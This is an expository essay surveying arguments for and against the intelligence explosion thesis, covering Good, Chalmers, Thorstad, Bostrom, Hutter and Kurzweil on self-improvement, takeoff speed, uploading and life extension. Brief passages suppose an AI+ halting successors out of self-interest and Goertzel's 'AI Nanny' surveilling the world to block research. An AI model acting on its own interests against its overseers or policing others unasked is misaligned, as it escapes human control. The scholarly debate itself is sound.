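# Objections to the intelligence explosion thesis: self-improving AI, mind uploading and radical life extension

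## What the intelligence explosion thesis claims

The intelligence explosion thesis is that once artificial intelligence (AI) can do AI research, it will help to build better AI systems, which will help to build better ones still, so that the capability of AI grows very rapidly. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement and the rapid growth an intelligence explosion. The second part of the thesis is that this growth will soon transform society. Some of the best-known advocates have also predicted that people will upload their minds into computers, and that medicine will slow or reverse ageing until people commonly live far beyond today's longest lives. The word "singularity" has at various times covered all of these predictions, so two people who disagree about the singularity may be disagreeing about different things.

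### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) of an "explosion" that would begin once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. He gave a fuller statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

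In the same paper, as quoted in the archive organism.earth, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He had stated both steps of the central claim by 1965, but he did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each round of design would take.

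The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as premises that an opponent could deny one at a time. In his usage, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises, each qualified by the words "absent defeaters", are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

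Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that this emulation will count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

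The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use what Chalmers called an extendible method, one they can easily improve, better systems should follow, just as new versions follow almost every computer program. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children.

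The last step, to AI++, restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. It starts with the first machine more intelligent than its maker and assumes that every machine in the line can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same ratio. After enough generations, the result is superintelligence. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis.

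A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a ban on research, a general loss of interest, or an AI+ that judged a successor to be against its own interests. Chalmers refused to define the term as "whatever prevents a superintelligence", because his conclusion would then have been close to trivial. If each gain in intelligence led to a smaller gain in the next round, until the gains dwindled to nothing, that would make a premise of his argument false rather than count as a defeater.

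Chalmers's time limits are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Other advocates made bolder predictions. Vinge in 1993 expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Such loose limits make the thesis harder to test, because a missed date such as Good's doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion. His premises are easier to test, since people can check fairly soon whether better AI systems are better at improving AI.

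### How fast the growth would have to be

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad opposes the thesis and states it more strictly than Chalmers did. Following earlier work, he gives a singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the break comes when humanity's fate depends on machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people.

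"Accelerating" growth can mean that the amount added each year rises (absolute growth) or that the percentage added each year rises (relative growth). A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially, which is accelerating only in the absolute sense because its percentage rate stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate also keeps rising, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

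Thorstad's examples, one of which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, show how much depends on the choice:

| Kind of growth | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2 percent a year | about 35 years | almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, Bostrom's example | 7.5 months at the start | 17.9 months |

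In Bostrom's example, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months, about three days after it has grown a thousandfold. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, illustrates the arithmetic using speed. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, although the two would reinforce each other. He accepts that physical law would stop the process before it reached infinity, but argues that it might stop far above the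 human level.

Bostrom also classified possible explosions by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one lasts months or years. He argued that one or the other was highly likely. Chalmers made a much weaker claim, which does not depend on hyperbolic growth. He suggested that superintelligence might be defined as some multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If intelligence doubled every two years, a hundredfold rise would take a little over 13 years, well inside his timeframe of "within decades".

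Thorstad's version also requires the growth to last. He illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or even faster for much of the century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of accelerating growth in AI would therefore meet Thorstad's version of the thesis only if it continued across several orders of magnitude.

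### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Others mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Whether step one has begun, with AI improving itself, can depend on which sense is meant, so these economists define four terms separately.

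A system has a feedback loop when its outputs later become its inputs. For example, a laboratory's programmers might use the laboratory's own model to write code a little faster. AI has had loops of this kind for a long time.

Research and development (R&D) automatability is the point at which AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. The term is "automatability" rather than "automation" because regulation or the slow spread of new methods might lead firms to keep employing people after that point.

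Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress while all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stay constant. This condition makes the definition usable as a test, because a laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may well advance faster for that reason alone.

These economists use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Good and Chalmers used the phrase more loosely, for very rapid growth through self-improvement, whether or not capabilities become infinite. The looser sense is the usual one outside economics.

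None of these guarantees the next, although Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine able to design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues observe that automated research could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find, or if the work ran short of an input that nothing else could replace. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, with people still involved, as long as it did not require more of them. Acceleration, in turn, can stop short of an explosion in the strict sense. If capability grew by 10 percent one year, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the year after, and so on by equal steps, it would accelerate for as long as the pattern held but remain finite on every date. The acceleration might also be temporary, a "growth spurt" that ends when some part of the work that AI does not speed up begins to hold back the rest.

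The same economists distinguish the capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. The two won't necessarily rise together, so step one could in principle happen without step two.

### Uploading and longer lives

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the term "singularity" to a wide public, described a broader change than Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil (2001) had argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble their present. In *Reinventing humanity*, published in The Futurist in 2006, he defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such wide effects, that it alters human life irreversibly. His account covers changes to human bodies and brains as well as self-improving AI.

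In an interview on Science Friday, he stood by his predictions that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, in 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects that around 2045 engineers will use superhuman AI to connect the human brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and he thinks it may one day be possible to move a person's memories and personality to a digital medium. In an earlier interview, MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, he predicted the routine scanning of brains, and the "reinstantiation" of their owners in computers, for the second half of this century.

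Kurzweil predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life for every year that passes. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he expects this in 2030 because of AI-led advances in medicine and pharmaceuticals. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* reports a wider range from him, about 2029 to 2035. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, quotes his 2005 book's claim that people will then "live as long as we want".

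Uploading has been linked to the central claim both as a route to advanced AI and as a result of having it. In his first argument for AI, Chalmers presents brain emulation, the technology uploading needs, as a route to it. He notes that Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI relied on estimates of when people would be able to emulate a whole brain. Chalmers also suggests that in a world with AI+, people might upload and enhance themselves to keep pace with the machines, perhaps with the help of AI+ systems designed to value human enhancement. Thorstad lists the uploading of every living human among the things that advocates expect if the explosion goes well.

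The difference determines how much of the thesis an objection affects. If no one can ever upload a mind, one predicted result of the explosion will not happen, but the explosion itself still may. If brain emulation is impossible, one route to AI is closed, but Chalmers named others, including artificial evolution and machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems. He also did not think emulation could support the argument on its own, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. The same difference applies to doubts about consciousness. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) note that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. But a person who hopes to survive as an upload needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person.

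Life extension is mostly a predicted result of an intelligence explosion. In the MIT Technology Review interview, Kurzweil described a series of "bridges" in which bioengineering would lengthen lives enough for people to reach a later revolution in nanotechnology and AI, which would offer "a real shot at immortality". The earlier gains come before advanced AI but do nothing to bring it about. The later gains depend on AI, and so does Kurzweil's early date for escape velocity. A slowdown in AI would remove much of his reason for expecting it by 2030, but it would not show that biologists could never get there by other means.

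## Objections from the nature of intelligence

In Good's argument, each new machine is more intelligent than its designer, and "more intelligent" has to mean the same thing at every step. Several critics doubt that the phrase has a clear enough meaning.

### A single scale of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single dimension, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". He added that people do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't have them either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the same assumption, which it calls the linear model. On this model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If two machines each beat the other at half of all tasks, neither is clearly the more intelligent successor that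 Good described.

Another difficulty is that researchers do not agree on how to measure intelligence, as Toby Walsh pointed out in his 2016 counterarguments, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises. According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thinks a better definition of intelligence will be hard to find because information depends on its context.

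The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak in New York in 2009 and complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. When people in the audience asked about intelligence, Chalmers said that his argument needed only a quantity "G", which Pigliucci found just as vague. The complaint applies to the talk more than to the paper, where Chalmers defines all three terms by comparison with humans and mice, and admits that the definitions make sense only if one can compare intelligence between systems. He also explains there what G is, which is his main answer to anyone who doubts that intelligence is one thing.

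Chalmers answers this objection with a version of the argument that doesn't require ranking whole minds by intelligence. It uses any capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, programming ability should grow from one machine to the next, and the reasoning should improve with it.

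Chalmers also gives a formal version, which is his earlier induction with G in place of intelligence. G(x) is the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) is the largest amount that x can build into another system. He assumes that people can build a machine whose G is δ times their own, with δ greater than 1. He also assumes that, among the systems in this line, one with δ times the G of another has at least δ times its G′. G then grows by a factor of at least δⁿ in n generations. At 10 percent per generation, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The link between G and H can be much looser, since even if H reaches the desired level only when G has grown a thousandfold, the process takes 73 generations.

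This deals with Kelly's objection only in part. The proof uses ratios, so it needs a scale for G on which "10 percent more" means something. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. A capacity that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 grows by 10 percent each time, but its logarithm grows by equal steps, which are a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitive judgements. Such a measure is easier to imagine for programming than for intelligence as a whole, because one can at least time how long a system takes to finish a programming task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers later replied that it would still capture something people care about.

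The move to G and H also creates what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. AI systems might become ever better at programming without becoming better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. Many psychologists believe that a general factor, g, connects people's performance across mental tasks. Others dispute this, and even if g exists in humans, the same abilities need not go together in machines. Chalmers expects the ability to calculate to rise with intelligence more reliably than wisdom does.

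Chalmers makes the requirement easier to meet in two ways. The correlation has to hold only within some type of system that people can build, and G has to correlate only with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a machine that is superb at programming and poor at chemistry might still write a program that is good at chemistry. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he calls its extent an open question. If he is wrong, AI could improve very rapidly at AI research and leave most of society largely unchanged, so this obstacle threatens the second step of the central claim more than the first.

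### Speed and upper limits

Walsh also argues, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, no matter how fast it thinks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who largely agrees with Chalmers, worked out in more detail what extra speed would do. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world whose computing power keeps growing.

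If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the minds notice no change, except that anything they can see outside their world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the minds, they have longer to think between one observation and the next. Their decisions should improve, but they receive less information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what anyone can do with so little. If the power is used to run more minds at the old speed, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter does not find it obvious that this continues as the colony grows. He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the minds improve their own algorithms.

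Chalmers accepts the distinction but thinks that speed alone could make machines far more capable. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Walsh's example works because a dog cannot play chess at any speed. But a research team can already do research, so a faster team gets more done, at least while it has the information it needs.

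Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He uses a formal measure that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can fully implement it. Hutter concedes that, taken at face value, such a maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

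In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy could become faster but never more intelligent. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes too much computation, so programs can approach it without reaching it. If perfect play scores 1, replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) would make their progress look explosive, because 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a player who improves from 0.99 to 0.991 has become only slightly more intelligent.

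If intelligence has a maximum, it cannot explode in the strict sense of becoming infinite. It could still grow far above the human level, unless humans are already close to the maximum. Hutter doubts that they are, but says he cannot exclude it. He also notes that near the maximum a tiny advantage might still decide which agent prevails, as a split second can decide a race.

### Bodies, culture and surroundings

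Some critics object to the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. According to Awret's summary, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen denies that the brain simply processes symbols and regards it as inseparable from its immediate environment. He expects an AI confined to a virtual world to lose much of its ability, and he doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. Nunn gives culture a similar role. On these views, a program that rewrites its own code improves only one of the things that make a person intelligent.

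Chalmers replies that designers can put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. He allows an extra century for this in his rough schedule for brain emulation. Heylighen also argued that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answers that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, and that an AI in such an environment would not have that problem. A critic could still insist that an algorithm in a robot body does not act in the world as a living thing does, but that would be a dispute about what acting is, and the robot might get just as much done.

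Heylighen's objection is stronger when it concerns pace. Hutter describes fast minds in a slow world running short of information. The same could happen to an AI that has to learn from people, laboratory experiments or its own robot body, because thinking faster does not speed up outside processes such as the growth of a crop. Such delays fit within Chalmers's limits of decades and centuries, but not within Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes, hours or days, unless simulations can replace most of the outside world.

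The economist Robin Hanson also thinks people should look beyond individual minds, but he draws a different conclusion. He suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence without any special help from AI. Chalmers replies that scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. He thinks a gain of that size falls far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

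### Whether machines can reach the human level

A more sweeping objection is that no machine can match a human mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. He based his argument on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought.

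Chalmers believes that all these arguments fail, but he replies that even if they succeed, the case for an intelligence explosion does not require an AI to be a classical computer. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, yet he accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might work by "subsymbolic" processes such as those in connectionist networks. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly that kind, so on Chalmers's reading, Dreyfus's argument gives no reason to think that they must stop short of the human level.

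Selmer Bringsjord, another contributor to the symposium, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so cannot produce AI++. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a more powerful class. If human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then that class already includes the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein's is near the upper limit of intelligence within it. Chalmers leaves one objection open, a form of dualism on which the brain is driven partly by something nonphysical that engineers cannot reproduce, though he sees little evidence for this view.

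Chalmers argued that engineers should be able to match what evolution did without foresight. Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out that any species considering the matter must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it fails to do so almost everywhere else, so our own case is biased evidence. The separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses does not suffer from this bias, and it suggests that intelligence is not so rare. Chalmers nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role after their criticism and relied mainly on brain emulation.

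The record of existing machines is hard to use as evidence about whether machines can be generally intelligent. In 2009 Pigliucci wrote on Rationally Speaking that AI had little progress to show after decades of attempts, and suggested that human intelligence may not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are. The argument from lack of progress loses force as systems improve. But a high score on a test does not establish general intelligence. Hutter describes Deep Blue as perhaps the best chess player on Earth and unable to do anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not show broad ability, and that a blunder on an obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A machine that passes a particular test therefore refutes only the claim that no machine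 could pass it.

Chalmers points out that a system well below the human level overall could start an intelligence explosion if it could improve itself or design better systems. He knew of no clear example and was unsure that one would exist. If one did, AI could improve itself very rapidly even if Lucas and Dreyfus were right about some human abilities.

### Understanding and consciousness

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept, for the sake of argument, that a machine might behave exactly as a person does, but they deny that this would show it has a mind. The machine might still lack understanding, consciousness or "intentionality", the property a thought has of being about something.

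Chalmers disagrees with them, but he sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. This does not weaken his argument, because each round of an intelligence explosion needs only a working design for the next machine. If a program produces a better training method, the method works just as well whether or not the program understood it.

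The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also stresses understanding. Her objection could matter more if she means that a machine without understanding will perform worse, since that is a claim about what AI can do, and people can test it by looking at AI's work. Chalmers adds that one may define intelligence as understanding. His arguments would then be reasons to expect machines with human-level understanding, followed by machines with more.

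### Lack of motivation and deliberate prevention

Even if some capacity can amplify itself and increase others along with it, people or machines have to keep using it. Chalmers calls anything that stops them a manifestation obstacle. He thinks these obstacles are more serious than the other kinds, and that the most likely one is a lack of motivation or a motive to stop. Hutter agrees that such disinclination is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, though he does not think it very likely.

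Governments could try to prevent the research by legal, financial or military means. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally thought the United States would not do so, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. Hutter compares the problem to the slow international negotiations over climate change. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would monitor the world and block further attempts until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a more capable ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was ready.

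The machines themselves might also stop building better AI. An advocate can answer that one AI+ with a strong desire to build better AI is enough to continue the process. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but earlier AI+ systems might be able to hold it back.

Shortages or disasters could stop an intelligence explosion regardless of what anyone wants. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, although Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz contends that Chalmers's reasoning, if correct, would show that the singularity already exists. As Chalmers reconstructs the argument, superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we are probably in one, and our creators will probably destroy us before we can threaten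 them. Chalmers replies that the creators would leave most simulations running unobserved, to collect statistics at the end, and would have little to fear from those. Prinz's scenario would in any case be a catastrophe, and Chalmers already excludes catastrophes by claiming only that the singularity will happen "absent defeaters".

Pigliucci thought those words left the argument almost empty, since any claim is true unless something makes it false. Chalmers's narrower definition of a defeater answers this objection for his own conclusion, which is about what intelligent systems could do if nothing stopped them. But the central claim is that rapid growth will happen, so anyone who makes it also has to estimate how likely people or machines are to stop. Chalmers says it is "far from obvious" that there will be defeaters.

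## Philosophical arguments that growth would slow

Someone who expects machines to become more intelligent than people can still reject step one, because each further improvement might come more slowly than the last. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, attributes such a view to Walsh, who did not deny that AI would surpass people but doubted that runaway growth would follow. After considering Walsh's six arguments, Yampolskiy still leaned towards thinking that a singularity will happen.

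Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical case for a slowdown. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He then gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. The reasons concern the burden of proof, the supply of new ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, and how much extra computing power increases intelligence.

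### The burden of proof and the supply of ideas

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if one should think it unlikely before looking at the evidence for it. He thinks this is true of the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it exceeds human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds that of mice. Its advocates therefore need strong evidence that such growth will happen, and showing that physics allows it is not enough.

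Thorstad's other four reasons add to what advocates of an intelligence explosion have to prove, but by his own account they do not make one physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of his working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract. The milder word suits the argument better. He also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is more than an argument about the burden of proof can establish.

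The prior probability should be lower for predictions of faster growth. Bostrom's example, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, has no obvious precedent. Doubling every two years would be enough for Chalmers, and transistor counts grew at roughly that rate for half a century.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. He thinks nearly all research eventually gets harder in this way, and cites falling research productivity (results per unit of effort) in medicine, farming and computer chips.

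Even a mild decline in the gains from each round of self-improvement can limit total growth. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 percent, and each later round brings nine-tenths of the previous round's percentage gain, so the gains run 10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on. Ability then levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value. With a constant 10 percent gain per round, as in Chalmers's induction, ability would grow without limit.

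Thorstad allows that AI researchers would have one advantage in avoiding the decline that human researchers face. Part of the difficulty for people is how much they must learn before they can add anything new, and machines are good at holding large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out for any researcher, human or AI.

This argument is right about what a fixed amount of research effort will achieve. It doesn't establish how much effort there will be, as Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote. AI systems can be copied, so the supply of researchers might grow fast enough to make up for harder problems. Economists have modeled exactly how fast it would have to grow.

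### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. An algorithm has many parts, and speeding up some of them does little for the whole once the others take up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours and that AI can speed up 90 of them but not the other 10:

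| Speed-up of the 90 hours | Total time | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| Instantaneous | 10 hours | 10 times |

For the whole project to run a thousand times faster, everything that AI cannot speed up would have to fit into six minutes.

Thorstad writes in summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck limits how far the process can speed up. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one. The limit also rises if someone shortens the slow part. Cutting the remaining 10 hours to 5 would double the maximum speed-up to twentyfold. The argument therefore holds only if some part of the work stays slow whatever anyone does.

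Thorstad's argument about software depends on whether search algorithms and neural networks, which people have worked on for a long time, are already close to the best possible. If they are, little room for improvement remains, but he offers no evidence that they are. His hardware examples are more convincing, because better chips require people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. He accepts that all of this could go faster, but not that every part of it could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a serious difficulty for a takeoff in days, but a smaller one for growth over decades or for improvements in software that runs on existing chips.

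Physical limits would remain even without time pressure. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, which many forecasters expect to end this decade if it has not ended already. Packing more transistors into the same area means putting more energy through it, which eventually risks overheating the circuit. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and quantum effects may begin to interfere at that size.

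Thorstad concludes that every route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles of this kind. Advocates such as Chalmers can accept this and still expect growth to stop far above the human level, and we cannot infer the stopping point from the width of a transistor. A company that cannot shrink its transistors can instead buy more chips or write better programs for them.

### What extra computing power buys

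Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved roughly linearly.

If intelligence as a whole behaves like this, its exponential growth would require enormous increases in computing power. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of intelligence, starting from zero, so that a system with a million units of computing power has an intelligence of 6. To reach 12, it needs a million million units, and to reach 24, it needs that number squared. Each doubling of intelligence requires squaring the computing power, so even exponential growth in hardware would fall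 far short of what exponential growth in intelligence requires.

The results for chess and Go, however, depend heavily on how one measures performance. Strength in these games is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. If a draw counts as half a win, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. So a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and for games the odds of winning are an obvious candidate.

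This does not completely refute Thorstad, because the odds of winning also grow more slowly than computing power unless each doubling of that power adds at least 120 Elo points. It is also unclear whether odds measure intelligence better than ratings do, and odds of winning do not apply to weather forecasting, which has no opponent. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used, and the same is true of Thorstad's. For step one, the useful measure would be how much more AI research a system can do with more computing power, which chess ratings do not show.

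Thorstad also argues from transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 on the best circuits in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. He thinks many readers will find that implausible, and that anyone who accepts it should explain what kind of intelligence could have grown so much. This is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware, but it shows little about how closely the two are related.

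Some evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its error on material it has not seen. Thorstad notes that these are power laws, which on the leading estimates fall short of the proportional returns that Chalmers needs. He accepts that models can suddenly gain new abilities as they grow, as researchers have reported, but says that nobody has turned this into an argument that an intelligence explosion is likely.

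### Chalmers's example of Turing

Thorstad then asks whether advocates have met the burden he places on them. Chalmers only briefly supports his proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant capacities to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent. As an example, he says that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person with a relatively similar capacity for design would have designed nothing of importance.

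Thorstad objects that Turing's case is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available and no bottleneck had yet appeared. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper, writes that the thesis would have to be true at any time. This requirement is slightly too strong, because Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only along the line of machines that leads to superintelligence. But that line may be dozens of generations long, and Turing's case provides very little evidence about the later ones.

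The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so his design ability set him apart. Chalmers can restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, since his version with the capacity G allows this. The example then fails for other reasons, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that he was only slightly better at design than an average person.

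These objections leave the thesis with little support but do not show that it is false. Researchers could now test it more directly than Chalmers could in 2010, by checking whether better AI systems also make better improvements to AI.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom divides the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The speed at which intelligence grows is the first divided by the second:

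rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom supposes that once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth |
|---|---|
| falls by half | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
| stays the same | Exponential: each doubling takes equally long |
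| doubles | Linear: each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |

Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance halves each time a system's capacity doubles. He defends this assumption with the history of computing. If systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while their designers' effort stayed roughly constant, then a system twice as capable was gaining twice as much per month, so each unit of gain took half as much effort.

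Thorstad replies that both parts of this history are wrong. He has argued that intelligence did not keep pace with the doubling of hardware capacity. The effort was not constant either. By one leading estimate, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising. If so, Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential growth.

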